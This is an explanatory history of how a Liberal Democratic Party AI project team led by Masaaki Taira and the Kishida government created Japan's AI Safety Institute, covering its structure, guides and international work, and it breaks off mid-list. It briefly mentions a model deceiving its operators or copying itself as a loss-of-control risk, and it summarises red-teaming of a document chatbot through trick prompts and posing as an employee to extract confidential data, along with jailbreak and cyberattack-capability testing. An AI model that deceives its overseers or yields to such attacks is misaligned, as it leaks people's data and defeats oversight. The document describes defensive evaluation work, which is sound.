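# Masaaki Taira's part in founding the Japan AI Safety Institute

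## Taira, the LDP's AI project team and the events of 2023

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the Japanese government body for safety evaluation, the testing of AI models and systems for harmful abilities, failures and weaknesses. It opened on 14 February 2024. Its structure includes 12 ministries and five public organisations, with a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Masaaki Taira, a legislator, chaired the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The team's work led to the party's formal request for such an institute on 14 December 2023, two months before the opening.

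Taira has been a member of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament, since 2005, when he first won the Tokyo 4th district. The Digital Agency's official career summary, *TAIRA Masaaki*, also lists a post from September 2019 as a state minister (a deputy to a cabinet minister) with IT policy in the portfolio. In January 2022 he became chair of an LDP team on non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates of ownership recorded on a blockchain, and by 30 March the team had published a white paper. A speaker profile from the conference organiser TEAMZ calls the paper groundbreaking and says the team prepared it without intervention from bureaucrats, though such profiles tend to be flattering. Taira took the same approach to AI a year later, with a small team working to a short deadline and publishing a white paper in spring.

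### How a party project team makes policy

The LDP's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, a working group of legislators with no legal powers, started on 3 February 2023. It belonged to the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, which Takuya Hirai led. Its members questioned officials, academics and companies, and turned what they heard into a list of requests. Outsiders did a good deal of the drafting. According to the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a draft of the team's AI white paper dated 30 March, four lawyers and a member of the consulting firm McKinsey helped sort the issues and write the text.

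A draft of this kind then goes to the Policy Research Council, the party's policy-making body. When the council approved the AI paper, Taira announced on social media that it was now LDP policy. The blogger nishio (2023) preserved a machine translation of the post, along with a party notice that the team delivered the paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023. Party policy is not government policy, and ministers can adopt, weaken or ignore a request. But they have reasons to listen, since the prime minister leads the party and the same council vets the government's bills before they reach parliament.

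"When I create a PT (Project Team), it almost becomes national policy," Taira told a conference in May 2026, according to PR Times (2026), a press release service. A tax change gives this claim some support. TEAMZ credits him with leading the party's discussion of the change, which from April 2023 spared companies from revaluing tokens they had issued and still held at year-end market prices. But a team's proposals can also become policy because ministries already wanted them, and it is hard to tell whether that happened with the AI white paper.

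### The white paper of April 2023

The team wrote quickly and in some alarm. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a Swiss business school had ranked Japan 29th of 63 countries in digital competitiveness. The government had issued or updated an AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022 but had no plans to do so in 2023. So the team first asked for a new national strategy, with a designated command post for AI policy. It also wanted computing capacity that companies and researchers could share, public records in a form that AI developers could use for training, and more Japanese data in both foreign and domestic models. It asked for pilot projects in the ministries, suggesting that AI could draft ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, and for guidance to schools on whether pupils might use ChatGPT.

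The new bodies the team proposed in its draft of 30 March were a support team inside government to help ministries adopt AI and an "AI hub" to put companies with problems in touch with skilled researchers. The draft did not propose a body to test AI models for safety.

The team also discussed the risks of AI. Since 2019 Japan had relied on "soft law", meaning guidelines that companies follow voluntarily. The team thought this approach was becoming hard to maintain, largely because the leading models came mostly from Western companies, AI products crossed borders, and rules very different from American and European ones could isolate the Japanese AI market. It therefore asked the government to study countermeasures, including legislation, in three areas: grave violations of human rights, national security, and interference in democratic processes. It also asked the government to use Japan's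 G7 presidency that year to help write international rules. The argument for staying aligned with the West applies easily to safety institutes as well as laws, but in March 2023 no Western government had such an institute.

On 9 May, the day the team called on Kishida, the prime minister announced a new panel of experts and officials on AI. He did so at a meeting with young AI business leaders, Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The panel, called the AI Strategy Council, advised the prime minister and ministers, and was the nearest equivalent to the command post in the white paper. Government work on AI was already under way by then, so the announcement was not simply a response to the team's visit that day. Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai had chaired a meeting of officials, the AI Strategy Team, on 24 April. Its agenda, in the Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023),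 covered the use of ChatGPT in government offices and preparations for the G7. The party's draft was more than three weeks old by the time of that meeting, so Taira's team may have prompted the officials' work too, but the dates alone don't settle whether it did.

The Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) lists eight outside experts for the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council on 11 May, and three of them had already worked with Taira's team. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the council, had testified to the team on 17 February, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony on 14 March. The lawyer Jun Okada belonged to the group that helped write the white paper. The party and the government were therefore getting their ideas about AI partly from the same people, though this does not show that Taira chose them, and Matsuo would have been an obvious choice anyway.

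Several other requests made progress over the year. Ministries revised their common rules on ChatGPT and similar tools in September, the cabinet included money for computing capacity in an economic package on 2 November, and officials presented the council with a first action plan for releasing public data to AI developers five days later. The minutes of that November meeting, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record all three. The request about legislation made the least progress. In June the council had told two ministries to merge and update their existing voluntary guidelines, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and binding law was not under active discussion until 2024. A year after making its requests, the project team judged that the government had carried out or begun most of what the team had asked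 for. That seems fair, but it doesn't show how much the government would have done without the requests.

### What the team heard after the white paper

Between 10 April and 7 December 2023 the team held 19 more sessions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at the first about the use of ChatGPT and other AI. Most of the later sessions were about applying AI. The members heard from a translation company, from Panasonic, from the city of Yokosuka about AI in local government, and from Amazon and Microsoft about the supply of computing power. They also heard from Shinichi Yamaguchi, a disinformation researcher who sat on the AI Strategy Council.

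The 18 July session came closest in subject to the later institute's work. Robust Intelligence, an American company that tests AI models for weaknesses, briefed the members on AI risk and third-party certification, in which an outside body checks a system and vouches for it. The company's co-founder Kojin Oshiba had already spoken to them about risk and governance in March. Certification and government safety testing both assume that a developer should not be the only judge of its own product, but private companies can provide certification without a government institute. In the early autumn the team turned to regulation. Two Japanese research firms compared different countries' rules on 27 September, and Google presented its approach to responsible AI on 10 October.

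### The British and American institutes

The Japanese government was working on AI risk mainly through the G7. At their Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders agreed to create a forum on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, and officials planned a first working meeting for 30 May (Komiya, 2023, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, Reuters). By 30 October the G7 had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In a statement that day, the leaders of the G7 (2023) called on developers to commit to the code. *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (European Commission, 2023) describes the wider framework, which has four parts: an analysis of risks and opportunities, the principles, the code, and joint projects on tools and best practices. The G7 had agreed on what developers should do, but it had not set up a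 body to examine their models.

That idea came from London. In a speech on 26 October, which the government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), the British prime minister Rishi Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed that the government first build its own ability to test AI models, and announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. On 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American one, as Rappler reported. The British institute opened the next day, formed from a government taskforce that had spent four months assembling a team to evaluate advanced models.

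The reasons for having such a body are in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Developers test their own models, but to no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results. Some tests touch on national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments can use. The institute would therefore run its own evaluations, carry out safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Its first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

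- abilities that could help people to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons;
- harms to society such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards against misuse and attack;
- loss of control, for instance through a model's ability to deceive its operators or to replicate itself.

The British institute's job was to find things out early enough for others to act. The government made clear that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

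The American institute leaned more towards standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) that the institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers environments for evaluating risks, and work with "similar institutes in ally and partner nations". This gave allies that wanted to take part a practical reason to found their own institutes.

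Kishida joined the British summit online on 2 November, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. In a statement for the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Japanese government welcomed the British institute and said it looked forward to working with Britain on AI safety. The statement did not mention a Japanese institute.

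### November to December 2023 in Tokyo

The minutes of the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 7 November, five days after the summit, record no call for a Japanese institute. One member remarked that the British summit and the Hiroshima AI Process dealt with very advanced, high-risk AI, while the Japanese debate was broader. Another, struck by how fast other countries were moving, wanted the council to go a step beyond its interim findings of May. When members discussed who should check AI systems, they talked about certification and audits. One member was wary of both, because audits are limited in depth, a system that keeps learning changes after its last audit, and a certificate can mislead people into trusting a model in every respect.

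Taira's team met the next day. Officials reported on the Hiroshima AI Process and on the executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed. The members may well have heard about the American institute at this meeting, since it was to carry out tasks under that order. On 29 November the Cabinet Office and the government's cybersecurity centre explained the UK-led guidelines for secure AI system development to the team. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came on 4 December to present the company's AI strategy.

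None of the team's seven sessions from 8 November to 7 December listed safety institutes as its subject. The term first appears in the team's schedule on 26 January 2024, after the LDP had already asked the government for an institute. The schedule gives only titles and speakers, so the members could have settled on the idea after any of these briefings, or elsewhere. But it seems unlikely that the team studied safety institutes for months and then won over a reluctant government. Britain and the United States had provided a ready-made model only a few weeks earlier, and CSIS reads Japan's quick response as a sign of interest in setting international standards. The team could add speed and a route to the prime minister, which it had already used once that year. Its agenda for 7 December includes an item on submitting a party proposal, and the LDP made its request to the government a week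 later.

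## The proposal of December 2023 and the government's decision

The LDP's request of 14 December 2023, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*, is an emergency proposal on making AI safe and promoting its use. The short text has an introduction and four requests. Most of it is about safety, and the party promised separate proposals on developing AI in Japan and spreading its use.

The party wrote that the project team's April white paper had helped to speed up the government's work on AI. It listed the Hiroshima AI Process, the AI Strategy Council and two teams of officials among the efforts that followed, and praised the government for acting quickly. But it said other governments were already moving beyond rule-making to more concrete safety work and bringing in people from national security and cybersecurity. As evidence, it cited the British summit, the British and American institutes, the guidelines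 on secure AI development from agencies of 18 countries, and President Biden's executive order.

### The four requests

The party first asked for guidelines for Japanese AI businesses that would build on the principles and code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process. The guidelines were to explain the problems of using AI in each sector, since some kinds of work, such as programming, would change a great deal. The party acknowledged that officials were already considering such guidelines, but it wanted the government to go further and work towards legislation so that companies would follow them.

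The party next asked the government to create, as soon as possible, an "AI safety research institute" that would cut across ministries and bring in experts in national security, cybersecurity, AI technology and other fields. The institute would strengthen cooperation with its British and American counterparts. Its work would include drawing up standards for AI, surveying and researching AI safety, and training people in AI governance, meaning the rules and checks that keep AI under control. The party did not specify the institute's staff size or budget, which ministry should run it, or whether it should test models itself.

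The party also asked for money to deal with risks, promote the use of AI and strengthen development, but gave no figures. It called for more work on safety technology, including cybersecurity and measures against disinformation. The timing was awkward because a supplementary budget with about 300 billion yen for AI had already passed on 29 November, and the science minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a week after the proposal that the next year's draft budget was nearly ready.

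Finally, the party asked the government to give the secretariat of its two AI strategy teams full-time staff. The teams' officials also held posts in their own ministries, and the party wanted to keep this arrangement because it helped ministries to coordinate.

### Authorship and delivery

The proposal bears the name of the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society. It does not name Taira, and it mentions the project team only as the source of the April white paper. Four months later, the team wrote in the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) that it had issued the emergency proposal and that the government had set up the institute in line with it. Both versions can be true, because the team belonged to the headquarters and could have written the proposal for the headquarters to issue. Taira's personal website carries the proposal, which fits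 with a leading role for his team, but the text does not show who drafted it or who first suggested an institute.

It is also unclear who handed the proposal to whom. The text has no addressee. The party published a notice when the team took its white paper to Kishida in May, but no similar account of a handover in December is known. The only possible record is the team's schedule for 7 December, which lists an item about submitting a party proposal next to a communications ministry briefing on the Hiroshima AI Process. If the item refers to the same proposal, that ministry may have seen a version a week early. But it could refer to a discussion among the members, or to some other proposal.

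### Kishida's announcement on 21 December

Kishida announced the institute at the seventh meeting of the AI Strategy Council, which lasted 25 minutes. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the agenda covered the results of the Hiroshima AI Process, the draft business guidelines and the council's tasks for the coming year. The experts praised the speed of the work, asked for help in putting the guidelines into practice and warned about fake images. Four ministers and a deputy minister contributed remarks, most of them in writing to save time, and none mentioned a new institute. The experts didn't mention one either, though one commented in passing on the value of work at new research bodies.

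Kishida, who spoke last, said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. He said Japan needed one too, to work with them, study methods of safety evaluation and draw up standards. The government would therefore set up an AI safety institute, with January 2024 as the target. He was evidently announcing a decision to the council rather than asking for its advice, and he did not mention the LDP's proposal.

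| | The party, 14 December | Kishida, 21 December |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI安全研究所, "AI safety research institute" | AIセーフティー・インスティテュート, the English title in Japanese script |
| Timing | As soon as possible | Around January 2024 |
| Foreign partners | The British and American institutes and others | The British and American bodies |
| Work | Standards, research on AI safety, training of governance staff | Research on methods of safety evaluation, standards |
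| Staff | Experts in national security, cybersecurity, AI and other fields | No details |
| Place in government | Across ministries | No details |

The party and Kishida both described a Japanese counterpart to the British and American institutes that would do research and help to write standards. Kishida's description was shorter and left out the training, the security experts and the cross-ministry structure, though the institute did get such a structure when it opened. The party had asked for research on AI safety in general, while Kishida specified methods of safety evaluation, which is closer to what the British institute was doing.

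The change of name probably matters less than it seems. The party used "AI safety research institute" for the British and American institutes too, so it was translating their title, while Kishida borrowed the English words. The borrowed title omits *kenkyūjo*, the Japanese word for a research institute, and so suggests a little less original research, but there is no sign that officials chose it for that reason. By April 2024 the project team was using the borrowed title for all three countries' institutes.

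Kishida was more cautious about legislation than his party, which had asked for work towards a law. He promised to publish the business guidelines by March, after a public consultation, and to consider, in light of international developments, how to make companies follow them. Japan did not pass an AI law until May 2025.

### Where the plan came from

The evidence that the party influenced the government's decision is not very strong. Kishida announced the institute seven days after the proposal, much of the content matched, and the team later wrote in a 2024 white paper that the government had acted in line with its request. But the party and Kishida were both following the same foreign examples, so their descriptions would have looked alike even if neither had consulted the other. The team also gave itself generous credit in the white paper, calling its 2023 paper the "big bang" of AI in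 Japan and the beginning of everything, and counting the Hiroshima AI Process among the results.

Press reports make it unlikely that the proposal started the plan. On 15 December, a day after the date on the proposal, Nikkei Asia reported that the government intended to create a body on AI security in the coming year and would probably announce it at the AI Strategy Council that month. Best of AI's *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk by new Japan body* (2023), a summary of the story, includes details that the party had not asked for. The new body would examine the risk of civilian AI being diverted to military use, and it would concentrate on advanced products before their release. Late on 16 December the Yomiuri newspaper also reported the plan, saying that the body would work with its American and British counterparts. Officials could hardly have received a request on the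 14th, agreed on a plan and chosen an occasion to announce it in time for a newspaper to report it the next day.

The government was considering certification of AI developers at least five weeks before the party made its request. On 8 November Jiji Press reported that the government was considering a system in which an outside body would certify developers, as part of its effort to make them follow the G7 principles. After Kishida's announcement, Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* listed the functions that the government then had in mind for the institute, including accrediting AI companies and helping to develop software for assessing AI risks. The party's proposal contained neither, although the team had heard about third-party certification in July.

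Kishida also had his own reasons to act. He had spent the year presenting Japan as a leader in AI rules, so he probably needed little persuading. He had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, and he told the council on 21 December that the work would continue and should reach countries and companies outside the G7. According to the Nikkei story, the plan for a new body followed the G7's call for developers to have a third party assess the risks of their products before launch. The British and American institutes added some competitive pressure. Taira's team wrote in its 2024 white paper that the two countries' announcements looked partly like a contest for leadership on AI safety.

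The official histories do not mention the party. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), slides from the month of the opening, the Cabinet Office and the institute, which publishes as AISI Japan, attributed the founding to growing international concern about AI safety and to the American and British examples. AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), published in June, gives a timeline from the Hiroshima code of conduct through the British summit to Kishida's announcement. A later version, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), presents the institute as an outcome of the discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, gives more weight to Britain. In this account, the British summit prompted a debate on how to put AI safety into practice, Britain and the United States founded their institutes, and Japan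 followed on Kishida's instruction at the December council meeting.

Such omissions are weak evidence when the documents are so brief. The English notice of the 21 December meeting, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council* (2023), did not mention the institute, although Kishida had just announced it at the meeting. Takaichi's speech on 29 February 2024 to the ministries and agencies involved in the institute is a little more informative. According to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), she mentioned a draft AI law by LDP legislators but not the party's request for the institute.

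The April 2026 paper is the most telling of these documents because it credits the LDP for a later change but still traces the founding to Kishida. It quotes the party's December 2025 proposal at length and explains new staffing partly as a response to it. However, the 2025 proposal required a response at the time, and there was much less reason to look up a request from more than two years earlier.

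The team could still have influenced the plan before 14 December by raising the idea of an institute with officials, either at its meetings or in private. Officials spoke at five of the team's seven sessions between 8 November and 7 December, and the Cabinet Office took part in three of those. Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of the AI Strategy Council, came on 28 November to discuss how Japan could succeed in AI.

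The idea of an institute could just as easily have come from the officials as from the team. In the proposal's introduction, the party cited Biden's order and the secure-development guidelines, which the Cabinet Office had explained to the team in November. Officials who wanted an institute may also have welcomed a request from the ruling party, since it would strengthen their position with other ministries.

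The other requests suggest that the party had most success with requests the government was already working on. The government presented draft business guidelines within a week, but ministries had been working on them since the summer. Legislation and full-time staffing progressed more slowly. In its April 2024 white paper, the team again asked for a stronger secretariat, and for a minimal legal framework for AI models that pose extremely large risks. The institute advanced as quickly as the guidelines, which is consistent with officials having started on it before the proposal. However, four requests are a small sample, and an institute without the power to impose penalties is easier to create than a law.

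The plan probably took shape between the AI Strategy Council's meeting of 7 November, where no call for an institute was recorded, and the Nikkei report of 15 December. An early draft of the proposal or a Cabinet Office memo from those weeks might show who raised the idea first. The party made its formal request before Kishida made his public promise, and the request probably added support to a plan already in preparation. Taira's team may have helped start that plan in November, but no document from the time shows that it did.

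## The institute opens in February 2024: its mandate, structure and early work

J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024, two weeks after Kishida's target of January. The Cabinet Office, IPA and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced it together. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists three provisional duties: studying standards for safety evaluation, studying evaluation methods, and working with similar bodies abroad, such as the British and American institutes. The director was Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher who had become an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan.

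These duties match what Kishida told the AI Strategy Council on 21 December almost item for item, but they match the party's request of a week earlier less closely. The party got the foreign cooperation and cross-ministry structure it had asked for, but it got standards only for safety evaluation. For security expertise, the government made the National Security Secretariat, the cybersecurity centre, the police and the defence ministry member organisations, which doesn't guarantee that security experts work on the institute's staff. Training in AI governance was missing from the main duties, though by June staff training had been restored as one of many planning tasks.

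The institute's research role shrank the most. In slides from June 2024, AISI Japan wrote that it did not carry out research and development itself. It would survey other people's work, help ministries write standards, and pass information between companies, academics and foreign institutes. December's press reports had mentioned two other functions, accrediting AI companies and examining advanced products before release. The first was reduced to helping officials consider how certification might work, and the second was not among the institute's launch duties.

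### A secretariat inside IPA

J-AISI, which calls itself a "virtual organization", is an arrangement among ministries and public agencies with a small office at the centre. The Cabinet Office runs a council of these bodies, which sets the government's policy on AI safety and was to meet two or three times a year. A steering committee of ministry section chiefs and people from partner research bodies was to meet monthly under the director and decide on the institute's own programme. The secretariat in IPA does the daily work. It began with five teams, for planning, technology, frameworks, standards and security, according to the plan AISI Japan and the Cabinet Office presented that February. Neither the LDP nor its project team has a seat in this structure. The ministries kept some control over diplomacy, since J-AISI has to tell or consult them in advance about the position it will take with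 foreign institutes.

The government did not explain in the launch papers why it chose IPA, but the practical advantages are fairly clear. IPA already worked on computer security. METI, which oversees IPA with the Digital Agency, planned to draw on the knowledge and contacts it had built through IPA and AIST, a national institute for industrial research. A new public agency would have needed its own law, which parliament could hardly have passed in eight weeks. IPA also had a suitable manager in Kenji Hiramoto, the head of its Digital Infrastructure Centre. He had advised METI and the Cabinet Secretariat on IT and led data strategy at the Digital Agency. He became J-AISI's secretary general and, from April, also a deputy director.

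The arrangement gave J-AISI no power over companies. In a July 2024 lecture, which the digital-economy institute JIPDEC published as *AI 規制について*, Hiramoto said J-AISI was not a regulator. It gave technical support to the Cabinet Office and other parts of government that were considering regulation, and mostly worked behind the scenes. It had 25 or 26 staff at the time. Hiramoto put the European Union's AI Office at about 60 people and other countries' institutes at 30 to 40, and said all of them were still setting themselves up.

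Staffing was a concern from the start. The council of ministries first met on 29 February 2024, for 35 minutes. Takaichi, the science minister, told the officials that the institute could not do its wide range of work well without them, and asked them to share what they knew and, specifically, to help with staff. Murakami then explained that she would run the institute alongside her job at Sompo Japan. She argued that she had contacts among researchers, software developers and corporate users of AI because she had been all three. The ministries and agencies described what they could contribute, but the Cabinet Office's minutes give no details. The request seems to have had some effect, because by August 2025 the secretariat included many people on loan from government and companies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). Murakami was still a part-time director in October 2026.

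The structure also caused problems. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), J-AISI wrote that its member bodies worked under different rules for handling information and that the many layers of governance made it hard to act quickly. Civil-service employment terms also made hiring harder. Britain had avoided some of these difficulties by putting policy and technical decisions in a single ministry. But the Japanese arrangement gave a small office access to much larger ones. In August 2024, five public bodies, including IPA itself, AIST and the research institute RIKEN, signed a partnership agreement with J-AISI to carry out joint studies and advise it, which partly made up for its lack of research staff. The ministries for health, agriculture and transport later joined the council.

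J-AISI's legal position has changed little since then. Japan's 2025 AI law provides for government investigations into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI was to give the investigators technical support, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

### The guides for testers

In February 2024, J-AISI planned to translate the main American guidance on AI risk by the end of March, compare it with Japan's by the end of May, and produce a set of evaluation perspectives in July and a red teaming procedure in August. The first comparison came out a month early and the translation three months late. The guides to evaluation and red teaming followed in September.

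Both guides are voluntary. J-AISI wrote them for companies that develop or provide AI systems, especially systems that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It based them on the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, and added material from foreign guidance and testing tools.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is a framework for deciding what to check when evaluating an AI system's safety, with ten headings: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The guide gives examples of risks and things to test, and advises on who should carry out an evaluation and when. How strict to be under each heading depends on the system. For example, a company whose system handles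 no personal information need not require a high level of privacy protection.

Red teaming tests whether a system's safeguards would survive a deliberate attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes 15 steps in three stages. The company first forms a team that includes someone who knows how to attack such systems and someone who understands the AI. If it lacks these skills, it can hire an outside firm to plan and carry out the attacks. The team agrees on what to do if the test breaks something, and warns anyone whose systems might be affected. It then works out what could go wrong, tries to make it happen, and keeps records. Finally, it reports the weaknesses it found, and the company fixes them and follows up on the repairs. J-AISI recommends red teaming both before and after release, partly because methods of attack keep changing.

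J-AISI tried this out on a chatbot that answers questions by looking things up in a company's internal documents. In an annex to the guide, the institute sets out seven risk scenarios for the chatbot. Several involve hostile users, who might type instructions that trick the model into revealing secrets, or overload the system until it stops. In one scenario without an attacker, an administrator uploads a document that ordinary users should not see, and the chatbot lets them see it.

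The team scores each scenario from one to three for how easily it could happen and from one to three for the damage it would do, then adds the two scores. The mistaken upload gets three for ease, because it takes only a slip by an administrator, and three for damage, because confidential information leaks directly. If the total is five or six, the company should fix the problem in its present system. If the total is three or four, the company can wait until it next replaces the system, and if it is two, no action is needed. J-AISI chose the upload for testing because it scored six. It left out a similar scenario, in which users read documents they have no permission to open, because the trial system did not manage such permissions.

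The main guide gives an example of how to test for this kind of leak. The team first checks whether the database holds more confidential information about staff than it needs to. A tester then poses as an employee and tries to get a colleague's details out of the model. If the model reveals them, the team checks whether its output filters block the answer. Testing in this order shows where the protection failed, which may be in several places that the company needs to repair.

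Much of this is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of software, and it is probably what most Japanese companies needed in 2024, when few of them were building advanced models. J-AISI was telling companies how to test their own products, whereas the British institute planned to measure dangerous abilities in the most advanced models itself.

The institute has since moved closer to testing. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with test data, so that companies would not have to turn the guides into test questions themselves. The next month it formed a task force with about ten companies to improve the tool. In July 2026 it revised the evaluation guide to cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. By then it had also reorganised its secretariat into three groups, one for safety verification, according to its slides from that month.

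J-AISI is also building benchmarks called JAI-Trust for generative AI in Japan. Eight groups are working on subjects such as bias, information leaks, agents and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Nearly 500 people attended a presentation of the project in May 2026, in person or online. J-AISI has also directly measured a dangerous ability, testing how well AI models can develop code for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, averaged 2.80 out of 16 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). J-AISI judged that the open-weight models had limited ability. This testing is much closer to the British institute's work than any of the duties J-AISI was given at launch, though it came more than two years after the opening.

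### Work with other institutes

In January 2024, before J-AISI existed, Japan and the United States started a "crosswalk", a comparison of terms and concepts in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. J-AISI published the part on terminology in April and a more detailed, item-by-item comparison in September. Other governments and standards bodies had already lined up their own documents with the American framework, so a Japanese company could also use the crosswalk to compare Japan's guidelines with those documents. J-AISI also checked its translation of the framework with the US commerce and state departments. Through this work, the two governments agreed on what their terms meant before J-AISI wrote its own guides.

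J-AISI worked with Britain mostly through meetings and multinational projects. In April 2024 it joined a panel at Stanford University with the heads of the American and British institutes, and discussed a global network of institutes with the American director, Elizabeth Kelly. It held talks with both countries again at the Seoul AI summit in May. The network launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members agreed to work on AI-generated content, joint model testing and risk assessment for advanced AI.

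In the joint tests, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. Japan and Singapore led the discussion of testing in different languages, which matters to Japan because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese. The members' second joint test was about how to improve evaluations across languages, and they published reports on it and on a third test in July 2025.

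By then both of Japan's original partners had changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network's members met in San Diego and agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had convened the network and still chaired it in August 2025, but by July 2026 Britain was the coordinator.

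J-AISI kept its name, and its official duties still refer to the British and American "AI Safety Institutes". The changes elsewhere were awkward for a body that Japan had founded partly to match its allies, but they do not seem to have interrupted the technical work. The members met again in India in February 2026 and published a paper on where they agreed about evaluation and what remained open.

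J-AISI also signed memorandums of cooperation with the AI developers Anthropic, in October 2025, and OpenAI, in May 2026. Its own account of its international work since November 2024 consists mainly of these agreements, the network's activities and conferences in Japan.

The workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026 was the first technical meeting between J-AISI and South Korea's institute, and 30 researchers and engineers took part. Suguru Nishimura, who had succeeded Hiramoto as secretary general, opened it. On the first day the Koreans described their policy research and their evaluations of AI models, while the Japanese presented trials in healthcare, robotics, data and the certification of AI systems. On the second day the Japanese explained JAI-Trust, and the two sides discussed how to test models in different languages and cultures. The Koreans also presented their red teaming of models that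 handle images and sound as well as text. This could be useful to J-AISI, whose own detailed example of red teaming is a text chatbot. The institutes described the workshop as groundwork for regular exchanges but announced no joint project.

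## Taira's later comments and the push to enlarge the institute, 2024 to 2026

In its white paper of April 2024, two months after J-AISI opened, Taira's project team praised the launch but wrote that the government still had to make the institute effective. The team asked for red teaming methods, expert staff, a study of third-party audits, and a high-level network linking the institutes of different countries.

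J-AISI published its red teaming guide that September, and the network launched in November. The team cannot take much credit for either, because J-AISI had put a red teaming procedure in its work plan in February and its director was already discussing a network with her American counterpart in April. Audits moved more slowly, and two years later the Cabinet Office was still planning to study a certification scheme. Staffing also remained a problem, and the party raised it again at the end of 2025.

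### Taira as digital minister

Taira was digital minister, also responsible for cybersecurity, in Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet from 1 October 2024 until it resigned on 21 October 2025. The post gave him a formal connection to J-AISI, because the Digital Agency is one of its member bodies and shares oversight of IPA with METI. But the Cabinet Office ran the council that set AI safety policy, so he could not have decided J-AISI's size or duties alone.

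The institute grew very little, from 25 or 26 staff in July 2024 to about 30 in late 2025. It received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, while the British institute had started with £100 million, or about 20 billion yen by the Cabinet Office's conversion.

In a May 2026 interview with Jiji Press, *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Taira recalled telling parliament as cybersecurity minister that "the world will see AI battle AI", and said this had come sooner than he expected. Two months after he left office, the LDP asked for J-AISI to prepare for "cyberattacks by AI and defence by AI". The similar wording may reflect his influence, though such wording was common by then.

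### The proposal of December 2025

The request came from the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee, which belongs to the same party headquarters as the old project team. (Web3 is a loose name for online services built on blockchains.) An annex to the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) lists the subcommittee's hearings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke on 29 October 2025, the day his company signed its memorandum with J-AISI. On 26 November, before the party made its request, J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, came to discuss how to strengthen the institute, and the Cabinet Office described similar bodies abroad. The members discussed a draft proposal on 17 December and issued the final text two days later.

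In the LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), the subcommittee wanted AI developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before announcing or releasing them. J-AISI would at first rely on other public agencies and private companies for this work, and later build its own research base and evaluate models itself. The subcommittee also wanted J-AISI to become better at evaluating cybersecurity, with more specialists and closer ties to foreign institutes.

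The government had reportedly considered pre-release evaluation two years earlier, in December 2023, but left it out of J-AISI's duties at launch.

The subcommittee made five requests:

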